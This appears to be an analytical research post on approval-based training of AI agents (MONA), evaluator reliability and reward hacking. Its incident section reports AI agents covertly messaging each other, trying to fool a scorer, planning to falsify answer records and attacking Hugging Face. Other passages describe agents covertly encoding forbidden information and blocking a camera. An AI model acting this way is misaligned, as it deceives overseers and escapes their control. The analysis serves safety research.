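Suppose a conventional action is worth 0 and the agent has one novel alternative, whose value varies from case to case following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of all novel actions are better than the conventional one, and about one in six is better by more than 1. Always choosing the novel action gains nothing on average. Someone who knew its true value would choose it only when it was better, gaining an average of 0.798 in those cases and 0.399 across all cases.

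The evaluator sees only a score, which is the true value plus random error. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value. If R is 0.25, three-quarters of the variation is error, and a sensible evaluator treats a score of 2 as evidence of a value of only 0.5. In general, the best estimate of an action's value is R times its score. Scores have a standard deviation of 1/√R, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √R. An unbiased evaluator approves the novel action whenever the estimate is above 0, and gains on average

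0.399 × √R.

At R = 0.25 the gain is about 0.2, half of what it would be with full knowledge. The fraction of the possible gain that the evaluator keeps is √R, which is also the correlation between its scores and true value. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.7 keeps 70% of the possible gain.

This loss comes entirely from honest error. Now suppose the evaluator also distrusts novelty and approves a novel action only if its estimated advantage is at least 0.5. At R = 0.25, the evaluator approves 16% of novel proposals instead of 50%, and the gain falls to 0.121, a loss of about 70%. With the same threshold, a perfectly informed evaluator would lose only 12%, because every good action it rejected would be worth less than 0.5, whereas an unreliable evaluator also rejects some excellent ones.

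At R = 0.25, a demand of 0.5 has the same effect as subtracting one standard deviation from the score of every novel proposal. Boudreau and colleagues estimated a gap of about that size between the most and least novel grant proposals, though some of that gap may not be bias.

### A hundred new proposals

Suppose a capable agent considers 100 independent novel candidates. The best is worth about 2.51 on average, while the one with the highest score is worth √R times as much, or 1.25 at R = 0.25. The proportion lost is still a half, but the absolute loss is 1.25 instead of 0.2. With 1,000 candidates, it would be 1.62. So the loss from approval can grow as agents get better at generating ideas, even if evaluators get no worse.

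The required advantage of 0.5 makes little difference here because the top candidate almost always has it. A uniform bias against novelty therefore does the most harm when the agent brings one proposal at a time, while unreliability does harm whether the agent brings one proposal or several.

However, candidates from a single model often resemble one another, which reduces the possible loss. If three-quarters of the variation in value were common to all 100 candidates, the best would be worth about 1.3 instead of 2.51. The evaluator must also discount the scores to avoid overestimating the top candidate. At R = 0.25, its score is about 5.0, four times its true value on average.

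### How reliable are evaluators?

Grant reviewers face a similar task, since they judge plans before anyone has carried them out. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian research funders and found that the reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. An earlier literature review, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cites similar figures of 0.19 to 0.23, although one study it covers found 0.80.

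Averaging several reviewers helps because their independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of an average of k reviewers is

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

The Norwegian funders averaged three to five reviewers per application, which raised reliability to 0.50 to 0.65. They would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Replacing unusually harsh or lenient reviewers would barely have helped, because stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

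Conference reviewers may be a little more consistent. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that two independent reviewers agreed on which of two submissions was better 61% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 between the two reviewers' scores, which is also the reliability of a single reviewer's score.

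For AI judges, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how consistently two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times. Their reliabilities were 0.58 and 0.77. In essay marking, with two raters and two tasks, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found a reliability of 0.71 for AI raters and 0.81 for people. The formula turns these figures into losses as follows:

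| Evaluator | Reliability | Loss if unbiased | Loss if also demanding 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grant reviewer | 0.18 to 0.29 | 58% to 46% | 79% to 65% |
| One conference reviewer | 0.34 | 42% | 60% |
| Average of a grant panel | 0.50 to 0.65 | 29% to 19% | 45% to 33% |
| One AI judge, compared with itself | 0.58 to 0.77 | 24% to 12% | 39% to 25% |
| AI essay raters | 0.71 | 16% | 29% |
| Human essay raters | 0.81 | 10% | 23% |

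The range is wide mainly because the tasks differ. Essay markers can apply established standards, while grant reviewers have to predict the value of work that nobody has done yet. Approving an agent's unfamiliar plans is probably closer to the top of the table.

Reliability also depends on what is being judged. At one Norwegian funder, reviewers disagreed least but had the lowest reliability, because the applications all received similar scores and even small disagreements were larger than the differences between them. A low R is less alarming in such a case, since choosing the wrong option loses little. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a related problem with AI judges. One standard reliability statistic was 0.52, but a scorer that never made a mistake would have received the same figure, because the set of answers largely determined it.

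### Agreement is not accuracy

Most of the losses in the table are probably underestimates, because they are calculated as if whatever evaluators agree on is true value. But an AI judge can repeat the same mistake 50 times, and the members of a panel can share a prejudice.

Several studies have compared AI judges with people instead of with themselves. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 AI judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, which would mean losing no more than 20%. On more open-ended tasks, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found correlations of 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. The last two would mean losing more than 80%.

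Bao and colleagues asked thousands of scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. No AI judge's ratings correlated with theirs above 0.35, largely because the judges gave nearly everything a fairly good score. If the scientists' ratings were free of error, this would mean a loss of at least 65%. But their ratings do contain errors, which lower the correlation even for a good judge. If the scientists are about as reliable as conference reviewers, a measured correlation of 0.35 implies a correlation of about 0.60 with their error-free opinion, and a loss of about 40%.

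The closest direct test of the formula is by Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. AI judges scored four answers to each question, and Landesberg calculated how much of the gain from perfect choice, compared with random choice, each judge captured. Five judges scored answers to the same 500 questions:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation among answers to one question | Share of possible gain captured |
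|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The formula predicts that the last two columns match, and they do to within six percentage points. The first column of correlations is a poor guide to how well a judge chooses between answers to the same question, because some questions get poor answers from every model. A judge that gives all of those answers low scores can have a high overall correlation without being any better at choosing between them. This may have inflated the 0.80 figures in *Judge's Verdict*.

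The result also depends on how developers question the judge. In the main experiment, with 5,000 questions, GPT-5 captured only 21% of the possible gain, partly because it gave two answers the same score in two-thirds of comparisons. In a separate test, asking it which of two answers was better raised the share from 21% to 61%. But that test included some very easy pairs, and direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers.

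In a pilot with 24 questions, the judge chose among several answers from one model, as it would have to in training. It captured 2.2% of the possible gain, although its overall correlation was 0.70. The pilot is too small to be conclusive, and Landesberg studied one-off choices, not training. The reference scores were also proxies for quality.

Research ideas provide a better standard because experiments eventually show which idea worked. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts 45 pairs of ideas in natural language processing and asked which idea in each pair had performed better. The majority of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Individual experts matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, little more than the roughly 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

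If experts really do no better than chance, the formula implies that they lose the whole gain. But with only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 63%, which would mean losing about 60% of it. A GPT-4.1 model that the researchers had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs chose correctly on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of a larger, broader test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports almost the same figure, 77.1%, for a much smaller model, and 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. By the formula, 77% accuracy means losing about 25% of the gain, and 61% means losing about 66%. Both GPT models are now old, so current ones may do better without special training.

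A loss of 40% to 65% of the possible gain therefore seems a reasonable central range for a single evaluator judging plans that are hard to check. A good panel might reduce the loss to 20% or 30%, and a shared bias could push it well above 65%.

### What would change the estimate

These percentages are shares of the possible improvement from choosing well between familiar and novel actions, not of the agent's total output. If perfect choices would make a company 2% more valuable, losing half of that improvement is a loss of 1% of the company's value. That is about as large as Terry's estimate of households' loss from short-termism.

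The assumption that novel actions are as good as conventional ones on average is probably too generous in mature fields, where people have already tried most of the obvious alternatives. If the average novel action is worth −1, the gain is only 0.083 with full knowledge and 0.004 with an evaluator at R = 0.25. The proportion lost rises to 95%, but the absolute loss falls from 0.2 to 0.08, so a high percentage loss can mean that there was little to gain.

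Comparing approval with full knowledge also overstates the loss for a developer choosing a training method, because the alternative, outcome-based training, relies on imperfect measurements. If measured outcomes correlate with what the developer wants at 0.8, outcome-based training keeps at most 80% of the possible gain. An evaluator with R = 0.25 then loses 38% relative to outcome-based training, compared with 50% relative to full knowledge. If the agent learns to manipulate the measurement, approval may lose nothing relative to outcome-based training.

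Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The model assumes that evaluators' errors follow a bell curve, so extreme errors are rare. If evaluators occasionally give a worthless plan a very high score, the highest-scoring of many candidates will often be one of those mistakes, and searching harder will gain very little. The model also assumes that the agent keeps proposing novel actions however often the evaluator rejects them. In practice, training can amplify a mild preference for familiar actions until the agent stops proposing anything else. An agent may also make its actions worse to make them clearer, as the legibility tax in mathematics suggests.

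Random errors in evaluators' judgements matter less in training than in a single decision, because a reward model can learn from thousands of judgements of similar actions. If evaluators' errors were independent, the average of nine judgements with a reliability of 0.25 each would have a reliability of 0.75. But evaluators are likely to share mistakes about unfamiliar actions, and averaging can't remove those.

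### Where the loss should be near zero

An action can be very strange and still be easy to judge. In July 2026 the AI system Claude Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture is that if a map uses polynomial formulas to move each point of a space to another, and never merges points that are close together, then it never merges any points, and another set of polynomial formulas can undo it.

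The counterexample is a map from three-dimensional space to itself whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Because the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different points. But it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows calculus can verify this by computing the determinant and substituting the two points into the formulas.

Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that 1,299 coefficients have to cancel at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Checking the map was quick. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives an independent computer-checked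 proof dated 20 July, the day of the announcement.

Mathematicians found a geometric explanation only afterwards, and Tao still lacked a fully satisfactory reason for one step of it, but nobody needed that explanation to accept the result. For the finished counterexample, R is practically 1, and an agent trained on approval would lose almost nothing by presenting it.

Even when evaluators can reliably check a finished answer, they may not be able to judge the steps that led to it as reliably. An evaluator who rated each step before seeing the answer might well discourage a promising approach. A developer with a reliable check could also reward the finished answer directly, so the loss from using approval tends to be smallest where developers need it least.

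### When opaque strategies can do harm

So far the model has counted only missed opportunities, but an evaluator who rejects what he or she can't understand also prevents some disasters. Suppose an opaque strategy gains G if it is good and loses L if it is harmful. Allowing such strategies pays only if the share of them that are good exceeds

L / (G + L).

If a good strategy gains 1 and a harmful one loses 20, more than 95.2% of strategies must be good for allowing them to produce a net gain. If 97% are good, allowing them gains an average of 0.37 per strategy, but if 90% are good, it loses an average of 1.1. A monitor that stopped half of the harmful strategies in time would lower the threshold to 90.9%.

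Outside games, nobody knows what share of the opaque strategies that agents discover are good. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the balance depends on how much good and harm novel strategies can do, and on how likely training is to find each kind. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA yet, because they thought the risks at the time were limited. Developers, in their view, could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a reason to reconsider that view.

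The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. These agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

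Much of this effort was wasted because OpenAI had not set up the check the agents expected. They believed the scorer would read the record of how they had obtained their answers, and some researched how to falsify that record.

MONA stops rewarding preparation such as learning about a scorer to get a better score later. But the incident doesn't show that MONA would have prevented this behaviour, because the investigation didn't examine how training had produced it. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a simple desire for a higher personal score doesn't explain.

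The incident is stronger evidence about the size of the risk. METR notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so any existing safeguards did not end the practice before another company suffered a break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, which makes the case less informative about products on sale. But The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

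The view that present risks are limited therefore no longer holds for the most capable agents when they have network access and many copies run at once. It is still reasonable for an agent that only drafts plans, or whose actions are easy to reverse. If the loss from a harmful strategy is no larger than the benefit from a good one, allowing opaque strategies is worthwhile as soon as more than half are good. More than 99% must be good if the loss is a hundred times the benefit.

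## Should approval depend on what happened afterwards?

The economic models and the research on AI agents seem to conflict on whether evaluators should see the results of an agent's actions. In Prat's model, experts stop conforming once observers are likely enough to learn whether the experts were right, so a developer who follows Prat would show the evaluator the results. A MONA agent stops preparing to cheat because its reward doesn't depend on what its actions lead to, so a developer who follows Farquhar and colleagues would withhold them.

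The advice differs because Prat's experts choose A or B and can't change which one was right. An agent that acts over many steps can influence the result, its measurement, or the person who reads the measurement. So a developer has to work out how much an evaluator can use results before the agent gains by tampering with them.

### Six ways to decide what to approve

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. All six can apply to the warehouse agent that proposes moving half the stock to another city.

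In the most cautious version, the logistics manager imagines finishing the job personally and approves the agent's move only if it would help with that. The agent therefore gains nothing from a plan that only it could carry out. For example, the manager will reject a move that pays off only with a delivery schedule too complicated for the manager to devise.

The manager could instead estimate how useful the move will be if the agent takes the remaining steps, without seeing those steps. The agent can then learn plans that the manager could never have carried out but whose value the manager can recognize. Farquhar and colleagues expect this approach to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The agent still gains by making the move sound better than it is.

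A manager with poor foresight could consult better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. The manager could then approve plans that only specialists understand. But the forecasters may predict a plan's measured result instead of whether it will achieve what the manager wants. In the loan task, traders who noticed that a summary secretly conveyed the applicant's nationality would correctly expect a high score. The evaluator would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

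In the other three versions, either the manager or the agent finishes the task. If the manager does, in a simulator or in the real warehouse, a trick that the manager is very unlikely to complete still earns the agent nothing. But the agent now gains by setting up a trick and nudging the manager into finishing it unknowingly. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, it can learn plans that nobody understands, and its incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The remaining protection is that it can't exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. If the agent finishes the task for real and the approval equals the reward it collected, MONA is ordinary reinforcement learning.

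The DeepMind team tested one outcome-dependent version of approval in the loan task. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary's approval depended on how well that decision scored. Because training did not change the frozen model, the agent could not develop a code with its later self. Instead, it learned to influence the frozen model through summaries that conveyed the forbidden information indirectly, and the applicant's nationality affected the decisions again.

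### Letting some results count

Between pure approval and ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer can choose how many later steps to include. The agent then learns to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴹrₘ₊₁ + A

where M is the number of later steps whose rewards count and A is the evaluator's approval at the step after those. A low γ also shortens an agent's foresight, but distant rewards always keep a little influence. With a fixed M, rewards beyond the horizon have none.

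The software repair is worth −1 now and 5 later, while a quick fix is worth 2 now. If the 5 arrives three steps later and γ is 1, an agent with M = 3 learns to do the repair even when the evaluator foresees none of the benefit. If the easiest way to tamper with the score takes ten steps to work, then with any M from 3 to 9 the agent gets reward for the repair but not for the tampering. Developers will rarely know either delay in advance.

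A longer horizon also lets the evaluator judge later, when it is often easier. Filan thought that some openings that AI plays in Go make sense to people only after about ten more moves. A master who would reject such an opening on sight might approve of the position it leads to.

However, the horizon is an imperfect control. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better after two steps ends badly. A short-sighted agent can also happen upon the first half of a multi-step cheat if that half earns reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such cheats, but it means they cannot prove that a short horizon rules them out. Each step must also be small enough for the evaluator to judge, and too small for the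 agent to do unacceptable harm within it.

### Showing the evaluator a simulated future

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recommends basing ratings on results for a different reason, to stop chatbots from misleading the people who rate them. Someone who rates a shopping assistant straight after a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. If it falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, it gets a good rating from a customer who will be disappointed later.

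In a method called hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether the product meets the customer's needs. The evaluator gives a rating only after seeing this. The simulation can be wrong, but developers can prevent the assistant's claims from affecting how the model represents the product, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, one on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings, then had 200 people shop with one or the other. They scored each decision 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature the person needed. A suitable product scored 1, or less if a cheaper one would have done.

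| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants got almost the same ratings before people knew the result, so an evaluator who didn't know the result could not have told which was better. But the outcomes were easy to simulate, since a product either had the required feature or did not. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for multi-stage processes. The ratings used in training also came from a language model, not from people.

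Farquhar and colleagues object that judging actions in hindsight addresses the wrong problem. Misleading a customer is cheating within a single step, which they think is usually easier to detect, while feedback that depends on results encourages cheating across several steps. They cite their own experiment with the frozen model. They would rather keep approval based on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways.

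The two experiments are compatible. In the shop, the result measured what the customer wanted, and the assistant could not change the products. In the loan task, the score rewarded the use of nationality, so any method that used the score to reward the summary would also reward covertly including nationality in it. Hindsight therefore seems reasonable for advice about facts that the agent can't change. It is riskier when the agent's actions produce the results, particularly if the measurement may be unsound. It may also help little with unfamiliar actions, because a simulator based only on familiar cases will probably predict their results badly.

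### Using results to train the evaluator

A middle course is to use results to train the evaluator but never to reward the agent directly. The evaluator learns from past proposals and their results to forecast how new ones will turn out. The agent's reward is the forecast for its proposal, regardless of the actual result.

Two research teams have built systems of this kind for scientific ideas, using citations as the outcome. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained a judge to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised a small model's accuracy from 64.7% to 80.9% on papers from 2025, which were published after those in the training data. The team then used this judge to train other models to propose research. Each model wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared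 every pair, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

By majority vote, three separate language models preferred the larger trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Citations contributed only part of this, since the figure was still 73.0% when the team used a judge that had not learned from them. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Si and colleagues found that AI-written ideas can become much less appealing once someone carries them out.

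Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, sorted papers into five classes by citations per year. Their trained evaluator put 48.0% of papers in the right class, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training. The rank correlation between predicted and actual class was 0.76 for their evaluator and 0.40 for GPT-5. If the earlier loss formula applies, training on results would reduce the loss from about 60% of the possible gain to about 24%.

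That is probably too optimistic. The correlation covers papers with many different goals, and Landesberg found that judges are often much worse at choosing between answers to the same question than their overall correlation suggests. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality and can be biased against novelty. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited in their first years. An evaluator trained on recent papers could learn to penalize novelty as if it had been shown to fail. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss papers that become influential late.

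The middle course can therefore let evaluators approve good actions that resemble earlier successes, even if nobody knows why those succeeded. Christiano thought evaluators couldn't do without this kind of reasoning. The middle course helps much less with an action that resembles nothing in the record.

### How the old incentive can return

Suppose the agent in the camera game sometimes blocks the camera by chance, and the log records two deliveries. If developers add that log to the evaluator's training data, the evaluator learns to predict a high score for blocking the camera and approves of it next time. After enough rounds, the agent will have learned to block the camera, even though it never planned to and was never rewarded for the deliveries in the log.

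A proof by Farquhar and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They show that if approval equals the later reward that the best possible agent would collect, MONA produces an agent that maximises the measured reward. In the earlier camera game example, the honest solution earned 0.9 and the cheat 1.7, so the optimal agent cheats. A more accurate forecast of a flawed measurement therefore makes the agent less safe. The perfect forecasts in their experiment were safe because they predicted what would follow from the *intended* behaviour.

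Developers can reduce this danger by training the evaluator on results that people have checked and by keeping the evaluator fixed while the agent learns from it. Kale and colleagues also gave the evaluator and the agent separate sets of papers to make reward hacking less likely.

Heath's learned evaluator for the camera game was a small-scale version of this approach. In the best run, it learned from only 512 examples, and somebody already had to know what the cheat looked like. Heath points out that its approval may have been too weak a signal to teach the agent anything, good or bad, so we can't tell from the lack of cheating whether the approach works.

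Training also seeks out an evaluator's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a reward model has to be reliable wherever training will push the agent, as well as on the data it learned from. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that gives three answers:

| How often the model gives it | True quality | Evaluator's score |
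|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The evaluator ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks accurate in ordinary use. But a model trained to get the highest score will give the rare answer every time, which will lower average quality from 0.74 to 0.4. Unfamiliar actions are rare by definition, so an evaluator is especially likely to misjudge them.

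### Rejected actions produce no results

An evaluator who overrates an unfamiliar action will approve it and learn from its failure, provided that the failure is visible. But if the evaluator underrates the action and rejects it, nobody will find out what would have happened. The evaluator's record may look excellent even if it wrongly rejects good actions, because most of what it approves works.

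Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), in *Endogenous Vindication*, study a similar trap. Clients can't start a project until an expert certifies it, and the result affects the expert's reputation and future pay. A risk-averse expert may refuse to certify even promising projects. Without results, his reputation never changes, however able he is. Here the expert blocks the project, whereas in approval-based training the evaluator does, but in both cases no one sees how it would have turned out.

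The public eventually learns the truth if it sees reports on the expert's other work, however rare. But if a report has a 1% chance of arriving each period, an expert who has stopped certifying will take at least 100 periods on average to start again, and clients don't recover what they lose in the meantime.

Caution can also make an evaluator's mistakes hard to detect. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) describes an adviser who warns that the standard way of doing a job will fail. A worker who believes the warning uses a more expensive method that succeeds whether or not the warning was right, so the success is no evidence about the adviser. In the paper's numerical example, an outside review produces evidence only once in 100 jobs. Workers stop deferring to a less able adviser after five such pieces of evidence on average, which takes 500 jobs. That figure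 depends entirely on the chosen numbers, but an evaluator who always substitutes a conventional action that works is in much the same position, because the action's success doesn't show whether the agent's original proposal would have failed.

### What a few trials could teach

Developers can find out what some rejected actions would have done by trying them where failure would do little harm, for example on a copy of a database or with a small sum of money.

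Suppose a conventional action works half the time. The evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that some unfamiliar kind of action works 70% of the time, and an 80% chance that it works only 30% of the time. Its expected success rate is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

so a sensible evaluator rejects it. Without trials the evaluator will keep rejecting it, even if it is in fact the better action.

Now suppose the evaluator allows ten trials. Each success multiplies the odds that the action is the good kind by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3. The odds start at 1 to 4. Six successes and four failures raise them to about 1.36 to 1, which puts the expected success rate at 53%, so the evaluator starts approving the action. Ten trials will produce at least six successes 85% of the time if the action is good, but only 5% of the time if it is poor.

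If the trials replace real work, they lose an average of 10 × (0.5 − 0.38) = 1.2 successes. Each later use then gains about 0.026 successes on average, after allowing for the chance that the evaluator approves a poor action by mistake. These gains make up for the loss after about 46 later uses, and over 1,000 uses the net gain is about 25 successes. The trials would not be worthwhile for a decision that comes up only a few times, or where a single failure is very harmful.

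Ideally, the developer should choose the trials by lottery from the rejected proposals. The agent then couldn't steer the choice towards actions that merely do well in trials, and the developer could estimate how often the evaluator's rejections are mistaken. The results should go to the evaluator and not into the agent's reward. The agent also must not be able to influence how the results are measured, since a falsified success would teach the evaluator to approve the wrong actions.

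Trials reveal less about actions whose harm appears only after months or at full scale. An agent that can recognise a trial may also behave differently in one. A lottery can select only from actions the agent still proposes, so if training has already taught it to stop suggesting unfamiliar ones, developers would have to get candidates from somewhere else, such as a version of the model saved before that training.

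## What else helps good unfamiliar actions win approval?

Trials can help a good unfamiliar action only if someone proposes it, and people who expect to be punished for failure propose little that might fail. Economists have therefore studied how to pay people whose job is to find something new, and they mainly recommend tolerating early failure. They assumed that workers dislike effort and often dislike risk, so the advice needs some adjustment for an AI agent that may dislike neither.

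### Tolerating early failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a worker who has two periods and a choice of two methods. Suppose the conventional method works half the time, while a new one is equally likely to work 90% of the time or never. The first attempt with the new method works 45% of the time, so the new method looks worse. But a success shows that it is the good kind, and after a failure the worker can go back to the conventional method. Trying the new method first therefore produces an average of

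0.45 + 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.13

successes, compared with 1 from using the conventional method twice.

The employer can't see which method the worker is using, and the new one may take more effort. A bonus for early success would encourage the worker to use the conventional method, which is more likely to earn it. In Manso's model, the cheapest way to get the worker to try the new method is to pay nothing for success in the first period and reward success in the second. Two successes in a row are fairly good evidence that the worker started with the new method, since they happen 40.5% of the time in that case and 25% of the time otherwise.

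Sometimes the best contract pays the worker for an early failure. Suppose the conventional method works 80% of the time, and the new one has a 70% chance of always working and a 30% chance of never working. Trying the new method makes an early failure 1.5 times as likely but two successes only 1.09 times as likely, so the failure is better evidence that the worker tried it.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea by having people run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. The players chose a location, a recipe and a price. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy for the business district and mentioned that the manager had never tried anywhere else. The best location was actually the school, but it needed quite a different recipe and price, so moving there was likely to cost money at first. Players received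 one of three kinds of pay:

| Pay | Rounds 1–10 spent outside the business district | Players at the school in the last round | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% | 96 |
| Half of the profits from rounds 11–20 | 82% | about 80% | 111 |

Players on a fixed wage explored too, but less carefully. Only 55% of them kept good notes on what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who earned a share of the later profits.

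Other players also earned a share of the later profits, but their game would end after ten rounds if they had earned too little by then. Only 45% of those who got to the end finished at the school. Promising a payment to anyone whose game ended early raised this to 65%. When Ederer and Manso counted every player's location after ten rounds, the harm from the threat of an early end was still clear, but the benefit of the payment was not.

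The three main groups had only about 50 players each. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) registers a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The repeat was still under way in March 2026.

Scientists' careers provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared American life scientists funded in two different ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its scientists a lot of freedom. National Institutes of Health grants have short review cycles, fixed deliverables and little tolerance of failure at renewal. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, and their research moved in new directions.

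But the Hughes Institute chooses its scientists, and may be good at spotting people who are about to do exciting work. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this partly by giving more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the Hughes scientists, and by comparing how each group's work changed over time. These methods can't adjust for differences that the selection committee saw but the data don't show. The Hughes scientists also had more freedom, so tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference.

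### What remains for an AI agent

Part of the benefit in the lemonade experiment came from reassuring risk-averse players. Players paid a share of all profits would each have earned about $1.50 more if they had matched the best group's profits. Many stayed in the business district anyway, especially the more risk-averse ones. But tolerance of early failure also helped the less risk-averse half. Ederer and Manso suggest that players may also have been too pessimistic about the other locations.

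Manso's workers don't mind risk. They need special pay because effort is a burden to them, and the conflict with the employer disappears if neither method is a burden. An agent that gets one unit of reward for each success in either period will prefer 1.13 successes to 1 without any special treatment of failure.

The problem returns if developers train each step separately, as MONA does. The conventional method is then the better choice in the first step, with a 0.50 chance of success against 0.45 for the new method. Trying the new method raises the average chance of success in the second step from 0.50 to 0.68, but the agent gets no credit for this unless the evaluator foresees it. The agent will learn to explore only if the evaluator gives it credit for more than 0.05 of that 0.18 improvement, or about 28%. To tolerate early failure in such an agent, the evaluator has to approve an attempt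 partly for the information it will provide. A developer who cuts off attempts that start badly would also recreate the threat that made lemonade sellers stay where they were.

Under approval-based training, the agent loses nothing if an approved action fails, so in that respect the training is already as tolerant as it could be. But the person who approved the action may lose a great deal. If a company blames its evaluators for approving failures and never notices the good proposals they reject, the evaluators have career concerns.

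Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, find that the cheapest way to make a hesitant adviser bolder is to pay them when a project they recommended fails. Suppose a hesitant adviser thinks a project has a 50% chance of success. Advisers recommend projects only when they are at least that confident, and recommended projects succeed 62.5% of the time on average. The organisation can make recommending the project worth 1 more to the hesitant adviser by promising 2 after a success or 2 after a failure. The success payment costs an average of 0.625 × 2 = 1.25 per recommendation, and the failure payment costs 0.375 × 2 = 0.75. The success payment costs more because most of it goes to confident advisers who would have recommended their projects anyway.

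Paying after failure is therefore 40% cheaper, even though nobody in the model dislikes risk. A promise not to punish an evaluator for a bet that was reasonable at the time but failed would have the same effect as a money payment.

Lukyanov and colleagues also found that an organisation should never remove all the excess caution, because the last project it would gain only breaks even, while the encouragement still costs money. Their model leaves out the evaluator's effort, which matters because an evaluator who is safe from blame may stop reading proposals carefully.

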